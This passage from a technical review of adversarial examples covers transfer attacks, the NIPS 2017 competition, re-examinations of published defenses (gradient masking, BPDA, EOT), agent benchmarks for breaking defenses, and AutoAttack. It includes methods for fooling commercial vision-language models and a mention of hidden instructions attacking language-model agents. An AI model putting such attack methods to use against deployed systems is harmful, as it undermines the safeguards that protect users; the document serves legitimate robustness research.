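| Inception v3 | itself (white-box) | 72.3 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Inception v3 | ResNet-152 | 25.3 | 16.2 | 35.6 |
| three ordinary networks | ResNet-152 | 35.9 | 43.5 | 69.6 |
| Inception v3 | robust Inception v3 | 11.3 | 7.5 | 15.1 |
| six networks | robust Inception v3 | 15.4 | 18.6 | 37.6 |

Adding momentum to BIM more than doubled its success against ResNet-152 without lowering its success against the source model. The trade-off between strength and transfer therefore came from using BIM with a single source model and does not apply to iterative attacks in general.

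BIM may also transfer poorly because its perturbations are shorter in ℓ2 than FGSM's. FGSM moves nearly every pixel by the full ε, while BIM often reverses direction. With ten steps of 1.6 gray levels, a pixel that goes up seven times and down three ends 6.4 levels from where it started, not 16. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that momentum makes the perturbation longer in ℓ2 and that this may help it transfer. But length cannot be the whole explanation, because with three source networks plain BIM transferred better than FGSM, even though FGSM still used the entire budget. Dong and colleagues compare using several source networks to training a model on more data, with the source networks as the training set and the unknown target as the test.

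The last row of the table overstates the danger to a defender whose methods are secret. Two of the six source networks had undergone ensemble adversarial training, as the target had, so the attacker had access to models closely resembling it.

### The NIPS 2017 competition

Researchers who test their own defenses have little incentive to find attacks that break those defenses. To address this, Google Brain organized a competition at the NIPS machine-learning conference in which independent teams submitted attacks and defenses as programs. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) describes the rules and results. The final round had 91 untargeted attacks, 65 targeted attacks and 107 defenses.

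The organizers collected 5,000 new images in ImageNet's categories and kept them secret until the end. They split the images into batches of 100 and randomly limited the change to any pixel in each batch to 4, 8, 12 or 16 gray levels. Each program had 500 seconds per batch. The organizers ran every attack on every image, clipped the results to the limit, and ran every defense on all the altered images. Attackers could not query the defenses, so they could not train a substitute on a target's outputs.

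An untargeted attack scored a point for each wrong answer it caused, and a targeted attack scored only if the defense gave the chosen class. A defense scored a point for each correct answer. Dividing by the number of opponents and images gave a score between 0 and 1:

defense score = correct answers / (number of attacks × number of images)

After the competition, the organizers also computed each defense's accuracy against its most damaging attack, and each attack's success against its most resistant defense.

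| Entry | Rank | Average score | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense: TsAIL | 1 | 95.3% | 11.8% |
| Defense: iyswim | 2 | 92.4% | 25.2% |
| Defense: Rafael Moraes | 24 | 87.2% | 53.6% |
| Defense: ensemble adversarial training (baseline) | 56 | 77.3% | 1.9% |
| Untargeted attack: TsAIL | 1 | 78.2% | 13.6% |
| Untargeted attack: Sangxia | 2 | 77.7% | 34.1% |
| Untargeted attack: FGSM (baseline) | 44 | 34.6% | 1.7% |
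| Targeted attack: TsAIL | 1 | 40.2% | 0% |

TsAIL, a team from Tsinghua University that included Dong, won all three tracks. Its untargeted attack was MI-FGSM with ten steps on an ensemble of eight networks, four of them adversarially trained. The team saw no transfer in its targeted attacks, so it aimed them at public networks that other teams were likely to build on. Its 40.2% in the targeted track therefore probably reflects how many defenders reused those networks more than an ability to make an unknown model predict a chosen class.

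The winning team trained a second network to predict the adversarial noise in an image and subtract it before classification. Small errors left in every pixel can still mislead the classifier, so the training loss compared the classifier's internal responses to the denoised and original images instead of comparing their pixels. According to *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (2017), the team trained the denoisers on 14 kinds of attack, most of them iterative attacks on ensembles, and averaged the logits of four classifiers, each with its own denoiser.

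Simpler defenses scored nearly as high. The iyswim team randomly resized each image, randomly padded it to a fixed size, and averaged the predictions over 30 such versions. The team used the organizers' baseline classifier, so randomization alone raised the score from 77.3% to 92.4%. The fourth-placed defense, which scored 91.2%, applied a 2 × 2 median filter to each image and then classified it with an ensemble of adversarially trained networks.

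The average scores overstate how robust the defenses were. FGSM came 44th among the untargeted attacks, so about half of the competing attacks were weaker than a method from 2014, yet each counted as much as the best one. A real attacker would choose the strongest available attack, against which the winning defense classified only 11.8% of the images correctly. The defense with the highest worst-case accuracy placed 24th. The baseline's worst case is a special one because Tramèr and colleagues published that network after the first round, which gave attackers white-box access to it.

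Sangxia Huang, the runner-up in both attack tracks, averaged the gradients over small random image distortions, such as perspective changes. This makes the perturbation less dependent on exact pixel positions. With seven source networks and ε = 16, the attack caused Inception v4, which was not among the seven, to misclassify 91.7% of images. The error rate was 58–63% for two networks with ensemble adversarial training. For targeted attacks, the same distortions sharply reduced success even on the source networks.

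*Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (2018) combined momentum with random resizing and padding. The combined attack averaged 73.0% success against the competition's top three defenses and three baseline networks, compared with 66.4% for the winning attack.

### Comparisons under equal settings

Researchers have since published well over a hundred transfer attacks, often claiming to beat earlier ones. In *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) tested more than 30 of them with ten source networks, 5,000 images and ε = 8/255. They measured the target models' accuracy on the attacked images, so a lower figure means a stronger attack.

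NI-FGSM and PI-FGSM are two popular refinements of the momentum method, MI-FGSM, that estimate the next gradient in slightly different ways. In the best combinations of methods, the targets' average accuracy was 42.46% with MI-FGSM, 42.45% with NI-FGSM and 42.42% with PI-FGSM, so the choice hardly matters. Nearly all the gain came from random changes to the image at each step. Average accuracy was 91.6% under plain BIM and 42.4% under PI-FGSM combined with adding noise, dropping patches of the perturbation, resizing and shifting. These runs had 100 steps each, so a large number of steps does not by itself prevent transfer.

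Li and colleagues then added other published methods to each of these two attacks. The three methods in the table disrupt a network's internal features instead of only raising its final loss.

| Added method | With plain BIM | With the stronger attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.6% | 42.4% |
| ILA++ | 79.9% | 41.5% |
| NAA | 72.7% | 42.6% |
| FIA | 80.1% | 54.1% |

NAA seems to improve greatly on BIM but adds nothing to the stronger attack, and FIA makes that attack worse. Three other methods average the gradient over many altered copies of the image at every step, 20 copies in one case. When Li and colleagues gave simple baselines the same alterations and the same number of gradients, the baselines outperformed the three methods. The published gains apparently came from the averaging, not from the mechanisms their inventors proposed.

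Some methods did keep an advantage. One fine-tuned a ResNet-50 so that the attack could draw on many slightly different versions of its weights, which lowered the targets' accuracy from 35.7% to 27.1%. Vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, were generally better source models than convolutional networks, and adversarial examples made with them transferred to convolutional networks more easily than the reverse.

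In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) ran more than 100 attacks on 1,000 images at ε = 16/255, mostly with a ResNet-50 as the source. Their published averages include the source, on which nearly every iterative attack succeeds, so the averages below cover only the other seven ordinary networks. The last column gives the error rate of an adversarially trained network.

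| Attack | Seven ordinary networks | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 28.5% | 40.0% |
| BIM | 19.6% | 39.7% |
| MI-FGSM | 34.3% | 40.6% |
| MI-FGSM with random resizing and padding | 50.9% | 41.4% |
| VMI-FGSM (corrects the gradient using nearby points) | 54.6% | 41.9% |
| MEF (seeks regions where the loss stays high) | 86.7% | 47.6% |
| OPS (random transformations and perturbations) | 96.5% | 60.9% |

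Ten years after the first ImageNet measurements, BIM still transferred worse than FGSM from a single source model. Several attacks newer than VMI-FGSM also performed worse than VMI-FGSM. Wang and colleagues blame unfair comparisons, in which researchers proposing new attacks left out strong earlier methods or compared an attack that transforms images with one that does not. Their own comparison fixes the number of steps but not the number of gradients computed per step, so part of the best attacks' lead may come from extra computation.

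The adversarially trained network's error rate hardly changed between BIM and VMI-FGSM, although the success rate on ordinary networks almost tripled. Wang and colleagues count every wrong answer as a success, so most of the adversarially trained network's 40% error rate probably comes from mistakes it also makes on clean images.

Targeted transfer, which the 2017 winners had not managed, now works between ordinary networks. The best attack, L2T, learns which image transformations to combine at each step. It produced the chosen class on an average of 77.6% of images across the same seven networks, but on only 0.2% for the adversarially trained one. OPS did better on the adversarially trained network, at 45.2%, than across the seven, where it averaged 23.7%.

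Success also depends on the test images. Liang, Liu and Pun found in *OTI* (2026) that transfer attacks succeed more often on images with small objects and weak texture. Two studies that use different samples of ImageNet can therefore get different success rates for the same attack.

### From open encoders to commercial models

Adversarial examples transfer poorly between speech recognizers, but adversarial images have transferred to commercial vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text. Because the companies do not release these models' weights, attackers use open image encoders such as CLIP, a family of networks trained to match images with captions. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) reports that direct transfer works less well on commercial models than on open ones, so it tests the commercial models with several source encoders and random image transformations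 together.

Recent tests use 1,000 pairs of images. For each pair, the attack is meant to make the model respond to the first image as if it showed the second. In May 2026, *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* reported the highest success rates up to then on OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models, with the largest gains on Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

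By October, *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) had tested five newer models: Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.7 Flash and three versions of GPT-5.6. Its attack succeeded on 66.7% of the pairs on average, compared with 45.2% for the best earlier method. Its lead was about 30 percentage points on the GPT-5.6 models, but only 7.3 on Claude Opus 5 and 9.9 on Gemini 3.7 Flash.

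*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes an attack that altered a picture of a woman so that CLIP models would represent it like a picture of a man. Claude Opus 4.6, shown the original and altered versions side by side, answered that they were two different people and cited their apparent genders. Grok 4.2 and ChatGPT 5.4 Thinking also answered that the pictures did not show the same person. The paper suggests that such perturbations transfer because they contain features of the target concept itself, and predicts that they will work on any model that represents images much as CLIP does. If so, an attacker needs a substitute model that represents images similarly to the model under attack, but the two need not have similar architectures.

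## Re-examinations of published defenses

Researchers have published hundreds of defenses against adversarial examples, many with high reported robust accuracies. Those accuracies are upper bounds, because a stronger attack may find adversarial examples that the original evaluation missed. To look for them, researchers who re-examine a defense keep the original norm and perturbation budget and mainly use adaptive attacks, which they design for that defense with full knowledge of how it works.

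### Defensive distillation

In 2016, defensive distillation seemed to have cut the success rate of attacks from 95% to 0.5%. The method has four steps:

1. Train a network while dividing its logits by a constant T, the temperature, before the softmax.
2. Record the probabilities this network gives for each training image.
3. Train a second network of the same shape on those probabilities, again dividing the logits by T.
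4. Classify new images with the second network, without dividing by T.

Carlini and Wagner found that defensive distillation worked by accident. Training divides the second network's logits by T, so the network learns logits about T times larger than normal. With T = 100, the absolute values of the logits added up to 482 on average, compared with 5.8 in an ordinary network. If an ordinary network gives "cat" a logit of 2, "dog" 1 and "ship" 0, a distilled network would give them about 200, 100 and 0. The probability of "ship" is then about 10⁻⁸⁷, which is too small for a 32-bit number to represent, and the probability of "cat" rounds to exactly 1. The gradient of the loss also rounds to zero, so it gives the attack no direction in which to change the image.

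When Carlini and Wagner divided a distilled network's logits by the temperature T, as is done in training, the L-BFGS attack of 2013 worked again. FGSM still failed, and they could not explain why. Their own attack uses the logits directly and succeeded on every image. With random targets, distillation raised the average ℓ2 length of its perturbations from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10.

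### Ten detectors

Some defenses try to detect and reject adversarial images instead of classifying them correctly. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten such methods from the first seven papers to propose them. They considered an attacker who does not know about the detector, one who knows everything about it, and one who knows its design but not its weights.

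Six of the ten methods did much worse than reported even against an attacker who did not know about them, because the 2016 Carlini–Wagner attack was stronger than the attacks in the original tests. One detector, which takes its input from the classifier's inner layers, caught 99% of adversarial examples from FGSM and another simple attack. Against the Carlini–Wagner attack, the best version trained in the re-examination caught 81%, and it also rejected 28% of the clean images.

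A fully informed attacker has to fool the classifier and the detector together. When the detector is a second network whose output D is positive for suspicious images, Carlini and Wagner treated "adversarial" as one more class, with the logit

(D + 1) × (largest ordinary logit)

If the largest ordinary logit is 5 and D is 0.2, the extra class has a logit of 6 and wins, so the system rejects the image. If D is −0.2, the extra class has a logit of 4 and the ordinary class wins. The attacker can run the usual attack on this combined classifier. On MNIST, the attack succeeded every time against one such detector, with an average ℓ2 perturbation size of 2.31, compared with 2.05 without the detector.

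Another method was meant to detect attacks from unusual patterns in an image's principal components, the directions in which a set of images varies most. It worked on MNIST only because the border pixels of the digit images are almost always exactly zero, and attacks usually change them slightly. On CIFAR-10, where images have no such border, the difference between clean and attacked images disappeared.

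The most resistant method switches off random units in the network and rejects an image if the predictions vary too much. The combined-classifier attack failed here. The detector still caught 60% of the adversarial examples, so the defense would have seemed partly effective if Carlini and Wagner had stopped there. They then attacked many fixed versions of the randomized network at once and succeeded 98% of the time. The detector did force the perturbations on CIFAR-10 to be about five times larger, but they remained invisible.

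Five of the methods added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) reports that combining detectors was not much more robust than using the individual detectors, and that attacks designed for the combination defeated it with small perturbations.

### Obfuscated gradients

By 2018, more inventors were testing their defenses against iterative white-box attacks. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defenses accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. They included every accepted defense that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven of the nine relied on obfuscated gradients, a form of gradient masking that follows from how someone built the defense. (In one-step adversarial training, by contrast, the network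 learns to mask its gradients.)

"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" (2018) distinguishes three kinds of obfuscated gradients. Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, usually because the defense contains an operation without a useful derivative. Stochastic gradients change from one run to the next because the defense is randomized. Vanishing or exploding gradients become too small or too large to use after passing through a very long computation.

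Rounding pixel values is a simple way to shatter gradients. Suppose a defense rounds every pixel to the nearest of eight levels (0, 1/7, 2/7, ..., 1) before classifying the image. Pixels of 0.490 and 0.491 both become 3/7, or about 0.429. Because small changes to a pixel usually leave its rounded value the same, the derivative of the rounded value is zero almost everywhere. By the chain rule, so is the gradient of the loss with respect to the original pixel.

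The remedy is Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the real defense forward, rounding included, but replaces the rounding with a smooth stand-in when computing the gradient backward. Rounding changes a pixel only slightly, so the simplest stand-in is the identity function, whose derivative is 1. If the loss has a gradient of +2 with respect to the *rounded* pixel, the attacker uses +2 for the original pixel as well and raises it. With steps of 2/255 and a budget of 8/255, this happens:

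| | Pixel | After rounding |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.490 | 0.429 |
| After one step | 0.498 | 0.429 |
| After two steps | 0.506 | 0.571 |

The first step has no effect on the classifier, but the second pushes the pixel over the threshold at 0.5, and the rounded value jumps by 0.143, more than four times the budget. Other pixels are too far from a threshold for their rounded values to change. If pixel values are spread evenly, about 22% can cross a threshold in the direction the attacker wants. The average change over all pixels is then 0.22 × 0.143, or about 0.031, the same as the budget. Rounding therefore hides the gradient without reducing the total change an attacker can make.

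BPDA also works with other differentiable approximations, as long as they resemble the real operation. The approximation makes each step slightly inaccurate, so the attack often needs more steps. Athalye and colleagues found that keeping the real operation on the forward pass usually matters. Using the approximation on both passes was many times less effective against one defense and useless against another.

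For stochastic gradients, the remedy is Expectation over Transformation (EOT), which averages the gradient over many random draws at every step:

average gradient = (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₖ) / k

Suppose the true average gradient at a pixel is +1, and the randomness adds a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 10. The gradient from a single draw has the right sign only 54% of the time, but the mean of 100 draws has the right sign 84% of the time. One of the nine defenses randomly resized and padded each image, much like the runner-up in the NIPS 2017 competition. Its inventors had tested it against an attack that used a small fixed set of resizing patterns, and had dismissed a broader attack as "computationally impossible". Using EOT, Athalye and colleagues made the classifier give a wrong answer of their choice for every image tested, even when they counted an attack as successful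 only if it worked in all ten runs.

The third kind of obfuscation typically occurs in purification defenses, which use a generative model to clean an image before classification. The cleaning repeats a computation many times, and each repetition multiplies the gradient by some factor. A hundred repetitions with a factor of 0.9 shrink the gradient to about 0.003% of its size, while a factor of 1.1 makes it almost 14,000 times larger. BPDA avoids the problem by skipping the repetitions on the backward pass. An attack can also search over the generative model's inputs instead of pixels, so that it only considers images the cleaning should leave unchanged.

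The table gives accuracies before and after the re-examination, where the inventors had reported comparable figures.

| Defense | Dataset | Reported | Re-examined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding (turns each pixel into a row of zeros and ones) | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| Image transformations, strongest version | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |
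| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend (purification) | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |

The BPDA attack succeeded on only 45% of images against Defense-GAN, a purification method for MNIST. Athalye and colleagues attribute the attack's limited success to imperfections in the purification step. They found adversarial examples that a perfect purification step would have left unchanged, but the real one altered them enough to make many attacks fail.

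Adding thermometer encoding to adversarial training made the network less robust than adversarial training alone, which kept 47% accuracy in the same study. The attack used in training could not find the worst perturbations for the network, so the network did not learn to resist them.

Two defenses, the PGD training of Mądry and colleagues and a related method with a much lower claimed accuracy, did not rely on obfuscated gradients. Athalye and colleagues could not substantially lower the claimed accuracy of either. This evidence is weaker than the evidence against the other seven, because the failure of one attack does not show that others would fail. Many later attempts to break PGD training also failed, and together they support it more strongly than this one does.

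More recent purification defenses use diffusion models, which add noise to an image and then remove it in many small steps. An attacker has to average over the random noise and get a usable gradient through the steps. *DiffHammer*, a 2024 paper cited in *Auto-ART* (2026), is one re-examination of this approach.

### Thirteen defenses with better evaluations

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share of new defenses tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. To find out whether the better tests had led to better defenses, they chose thirteen defenses from three leading conferences to illustrate different ideas, and reported on every one, whatever the result. Most had already faced some adaptive attack, although the descriptions of three mention none.

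They lowered the accuracy of all thirteen. The table shows some of the CIFAR-10 results, with an ℓ∞ budget of about 8/255 except where noted.

| Defense | Reported | Re-examined |
|---|---|---|
| k-Winners-Take-All with adversarial training (keeps only the largest signals in each layer) | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| Error-correcting codes (each network learns a different yes-or-no question) | 57% | under 5% |
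| Ensemble diversity, ε = 0.01 (networks trained to differ on the wrong classes) | 48.4% | 0% |
| Mixup inference (blends the image with others) | about 57% | 43.9% |
| ME-Net with adversarial training (deletes pixels and reconstructs the image) | 50% | 32% |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training (one detector per class) | 55% | 37% |

Some of these defenses failed completely even though accuracy under attack stayed above zero. The network used in mixup inference had 42.5% accuracy under attack without the defense, so blending in other images added almost nothing. ME-Net's 32% is lower than the 40% or more that the same architecture reaches with adversarial training alone. ME-Net did have some effect without adversarial training, however. Tramèr and colleagues could not reduce the accuracy of its underlying classifier below 10%, although that classifier had trained only on ordinary images with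 pixels deleted and reconstructed.

The ensemble-diversity defense had no unusual operations that could hide its gradients, but its inventors stopped their attack too early, after ten steps. Tripling the step size cut accuracy from 48% to 26%. Accuracy fell to 20% with 50 steps, 10% with 250 steps, and 7% with three runs per image. For the remaining images, Tramèr and colleagues used an attack that starts from a badly distorted, misclassified image and moves along the decision boundary toward the original. Repeating this attack a few times reduced accuracy to zero. The inventors had used many attacks, but several were close variants of BIM, and such variants tend to fail on the same images.

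k-Winners-Take-All was designed to obscure its gradients. A tiny change to the image changes which signals are largest, so the loss jumps up and down and the gradient at any one point is a poor guide to the loss nearby. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out the jumps by averaging the slope over 20,000 random points near the image. An attack that took 100 steps using this estimate reduced accuracy to nearly zero.

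Other evaluations failed because the attack optimized the wrong objective. One detector, "The Odds are Odd", adds noise to an image and rejects it if the logits change in an unusual way. It catches PGD examples because the classifier is too confident about them, and minimum-norm examples because they lie so close to the decision boundary that noise pushes them back over it. The original evaluation combined PGD with EOT, but the classifier was still too confident about the resulting examples. Tramèr and colleagues instead picked a clean image from another class and changed the attacked image until its logits matched. The detector caught 17% of the resulting images, down from a reported 71.4%, and none when the attack also averaged over the noise.

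The asymmetrical training defense at first seemed sound even to Tramèr and colleagues. It uses a separate detector for each class and chooses the class with the highest score. The original evaluation used an attack that maximized the highest score among the wrong classes, but this can also raise the score of the correct class. If the scores for "cat" and "dog" start at 5 and 3 and the attack raises both by 4, its objective rises from 3 to 7 but the answer is still "cat". Tramèr and colleagues instead maximized the difference between a chosen wrong class's score and the highest score among the other classes, trying each wrong class in turn. Accuracy fell from 55% to 37%, and doubling the steps and adding restarts lowered it by only about one more point.

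None of these attacks needed a new technique, and all were simpler than the adaptive attacks in the original papers. All but one of the groups that proposed the defenses confirmed that the attacks worked, and the other did not reply. Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen defenses for variety, so the results do not give a failure rate for defenses in general. But the defenses had passed peer review at selective conferences, so they were unlikely to be much weaker than typical ones.

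### Warning signs

A reader can often spot a weak evaluation from the published numbers alone. In 2019, Carlini and colleagues published a checklist based on earlier re-examinations, which includes several comparisons that should always have the same outcome.

Iterative attacks should cause more errors than one-step attacks, because an iterative attack can begin with the same step and then improve on it. If one-step FGSM causes more errors than iterative PGD, PGD has probably become stuck at a local maximum or been run with the wrong settings.

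White-box attacks should do better than black-box attacks, because a white-box attacker has the gradients as well as everything a black-box attacker has. If examples transferred from another network cause more errors than direct gradient attacks, the gradients are probably misleading. The thermometer defense with adversarial training showed this sign before anyone re-examined it, with 80% accuracy under its inventors' white-box attack but only 67% on examples transferred from another model. Carlini and colleagues recommend comparing the attacks image by image, because an average can hide images on which only the gradient-free attack succeeds. The test is less useful for randomized defenses, which also tend to defeat gradient-free attacks.

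Very large perturbation budgets should reduce accuracy to zero, or at least to the level of guessing, because an attacker with no limit can replace the image with one from another class. The error-correcting-code defense still had nearly 40% accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, which is enough to turn every image the same gray. Its inventors had presented the same accuracy curve as evidence against gradient masking, because accuracy fell quickly as the budget grew.

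Athalye and colleagues list two related signs. One is that trying about 100,000 random points within the budget finds adversarial examples where a gradient attack finds none. The other is that a larger budget makes an attack less successful, which should never happen because the larger budget permits every image that the smaller one does.

All of these signs indicate problems with the attack, so a defense that shows none of them is not necessarily robust. Carlini and colleagues warn that a completely ineffective defense could pass every item on their list. For example, the asymmetrical training defense's gradients were fine, and only the attack's objective was wrong.

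### Ensemble Everything Everywhere

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) proposed a defense that seemed to offer high robustness without adversarial training. The defense gives a network several noisy copies of an image at different resolutions and collects predictions from several of the network's layers. A rule called CrossMax combines these predictions by rescaling the scores so that no single layer or class can dominate, then taking, for example, the third-highest score for each class. When an attack with no limit on the size of its changes altered a blank image until the network classified it as a cat, the result contained visible cat-like features. This was encouraging because researchers had seen the same effect in networks that were actually robust.

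In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) trained the defense with its published code and attacked it at 8/255. From the fourth row of the table onward, each attack adds to the one in the row above.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
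| Made on a copy that averages the predictions instead of using CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| EOT | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More averaging, adjusted steps and a loss based on logit margins | 11.3% | 13.8% |

The largest single drop on CIFAR-10 came from making the adversarial examples without CrossMax, which had been masking the gradients, and then testing them on the full defense. The tests used only 100 images, so the results are uncertain by several points, but this is small compared with a fall of 50 points on CIFAR-10.

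A known check would have revealed the problem earlier. The test from *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* plants adversarial examples in a modified model, and the original evaluation found them only 60% of the time. Zhang and colleagues also point out that AutoAttack was not enough here because nobody had adapted it to the defense. *AutoDojo* (2026) reports a similar problem in tests of ten defenses that protect language-model agents from malicious instructions hidden in their data. Fixed attacks often made these defenses look more effective than they were.

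The first version of the re-examination contained an error. The attack ran in several stages, and the code applied the limit to each stage's change from the previous result, so the total change could grow to ten times the limit. Stanislav Fort, one of the defense's inventors, found the bug, and the figures above come from the corrected version. Zhang and colleagues now recommend saving the adversarial images and checking them with a separate program that runs only the original defense and measures the size of the change.

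### Can agents do this work?

Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because each defense needs its own analysis. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language-model agents could do that analysis. An agent receives a defense's code and 1,000 images and has to produce adversarial versions within the usual limit on perturbation size. It succeeds if the defense's accuracy on them falls below half its accuracy on the clean images.

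The benchmark contains 51 real implementations from research projects and 24 exercises from a course on evaluating robustness, which also use published defenses but with code rewritten to be short and clear. To find the real implementations, the team searched more than 600,000 papers and narrowed them to 1,652 that might describe a defense. Of these, 211 certainly did, had public code and differed enough from one another. The team could run the code from only 46 of the 211 papers. The rest usually failed because they depended on outdated software or lacked instructions. The collection is the broadest so far, but it favors defenses with well-maintained code.

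The agent worked through four tasks: running the defense on an image, making the defense differentiable, attacking it with FGSM, and extending that to an iterative attack.

| Model | Exercises broken | Real defenses broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |

One figure caption in the paper gives 17% instead of 13% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on real defenses. Either way, the gap between exercises and real code is large. Most of the difficulty came before the attack. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 real defenses running in a usable form and made 22 of them differentiable. FGSM worked on 13, and the iterative attack on 11. No model broke any of the 16 defenses written in an old version of the TensorFlow library, because the agents kept calling functions that did not exist in it. The agent never found a fix when an obfuscated gradient interfered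 with the iterative attack.

The success criterion is also rough. The PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues kept 45.8% accuracy under attack, just above half its clean accuracy. A slightly stronger attack that reduced accuracy to 43% would count as breaking the defense, although the network's inventors never claimed much higher accuracy under attack. A sufficiently robust defense can never count as broken, so even a perfect agent might not reach a 100% success rate.

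These scores date from March 2025, and both models are now several generations old. Later studies suggest that agents have become much more capable at related work. *Claudini* (2026) describes a system of agents that invented white-box attacks on language models and outperformed more than 30 existing methods. The paper proposes using such agents to probe new defenses, which would automate much of what Tramèr and colleagues thought required a person. In *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (Eniolade, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 each completed all 18 runs of a security audit on medical prediction models, including an FGSM test. But these agents followed written instructions with pseudocode for each attack. They did not have to work out why a defense resisted the standard attacks, which is the hard part of a re-examination.

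## Standard attack suites and leaderboards

Adaptive attacks take expert work for every new defense, and two evaluators may attack the same defense in different ways. Researchers who want to compare many models therefore run one fixed set of attacks on all of them, usually AutoAttack. Croce and Hein built AutoAttack from four attacks that need no tuning and introduced it in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (2020). They had found that even researchers who tried to follow published guidelines could badly overestimate the robustness of their own defenses.

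### A step size that adjusts itself

Two of the four attacks are versions of PGD. Croce and Hein traced some of PGD's failures to its fixed step size. The best step size differs between networks, and with most step sizes the loss levels off after a few iterations, so running the attack for longer achieves little.

Their version, Auto-PGD (APGD), only needs to know how many iterations it may run. Its first steps have size 2ε, which is 16 gray levels at the usual CIFAR-10 budget and enough to cross a pixel's whole permitted range. At set checkpoints the attack then decides whether to halve the step. In a run of 100 iterations, these come after iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99, so the attack explores widely before it begins to refine. It halves the step in either of two cases:

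- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
- The attack kept its step size at the last checkpoint and has not improved on its best loss since.

At the first checkpoint, for example, the attack halves its step size to 8 gray levels if 16 or fewer of the 22 steps raised the loss. After each halving, it returns to the image with the highest loss so far. Each update also includes momentum, combining 75% of the new step with 25% of the previous change.

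Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of PGD on 43 networks trained to resist ℓ∞ perturbations. With the cross-entropy loss, APGD did better than the best of the six on 32 networks. It did worse mainly where a defense masked its gradients and very large steps worked best. The average gain was small, with accuracy averaging 54.0% under APGD and 54.8% under the PGD version that most often did best. Replacing cross-entropy with a new loss made more difference, lowering average accuracy under APGD to 48.5%.

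### A loss that ignores the scale of the logits

The new loss is the difference-of-logits ratio (DLR):

DLR = −(logit of the correct class − largest other logit) / (largest logit − third-largest logit)

It lies between −1 and 0 while the network is right and becomes positive when the network errs. Suppose a network gives a picture of a cat the logits 2 for "cat", 1 for "dog" and 0 for "ship". Multiplying all the logits by 10 or 100 changes none of the network's answers, but it does change the older losses:

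| Logits (cat, dog, ship) | Cross-entropy | Logit margin (dog − cat) | DLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 0.41 | −1 | −0.5 |
| 20, 10, 0 | 0.00005 | −10 | −0.5 |
| 200, 100, 0 | 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | −100 | −0.5 |

In the last row, the gradient of cross-entropy may round to zero, as it did with defensive distillation. Carlini and Wagner's logit margin still has a usable gradient there, but its size depends on the scale of the logits. The DLR loss has the same value in every row, so its gradient with respect to the pixels is also the same. Adding a constant to all the logits does not change the DLR loss either, because it contains only differences between logits.

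One CIFAR-10 network in the study had a clean accuracy of 81.3%, and APGD with cross-entropy lowered this only to 79.7%. Almost every entry of the gradient was zero. Dividing the logits by a constant made ordinary PGD much more effective, and APGD with the DLR loss lowered accuracy to 41.2% without this rescaling.

AutoAttack uses a targeted form of this loss. It runs once against each of the nine wrong classes with the highest scores on the original image, and any wrong answer counts as a success. These nine runs lowered accuracy more than five untargeted runs did in 35 of 36 cases on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet networks, in one case by 12 points more.

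### FAB and Square Attack

The third attack, Fast Adaptive Boundary (FAB), searches for the smallest perturbation that causes an error. Like DeepFool, it uses the gradients of the logits to estimate where the decision boundary is. An untargeted version needs a gradient for every class at every step, which means 1,000 gradients per step on ImageNet. AutoAttack therefore runs FAB against one target class at a time, using the same kind of targets as APGD, and estimates only the boundary between that class and the correct one.

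Square Attack uses no gradients. It randomly changes square patches of the image and keeps a change only if it moves the network's scores closer to an error. AutoAttack runs it for 5,000 tries per image. On CIFAR-10 it is usually much weaker than the gradient attacks, but it can succeed where a defense has masked its gradients. It was the strongest attack, or tied for strongest, on all nine MNIST networks.

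AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if all four of its attacks fail on it. The table gives the accuracy of four CIFAR-10 networks at a perturbation size of about 8/255 and shows why Croce and Hein wanted attacks that work in different ways.

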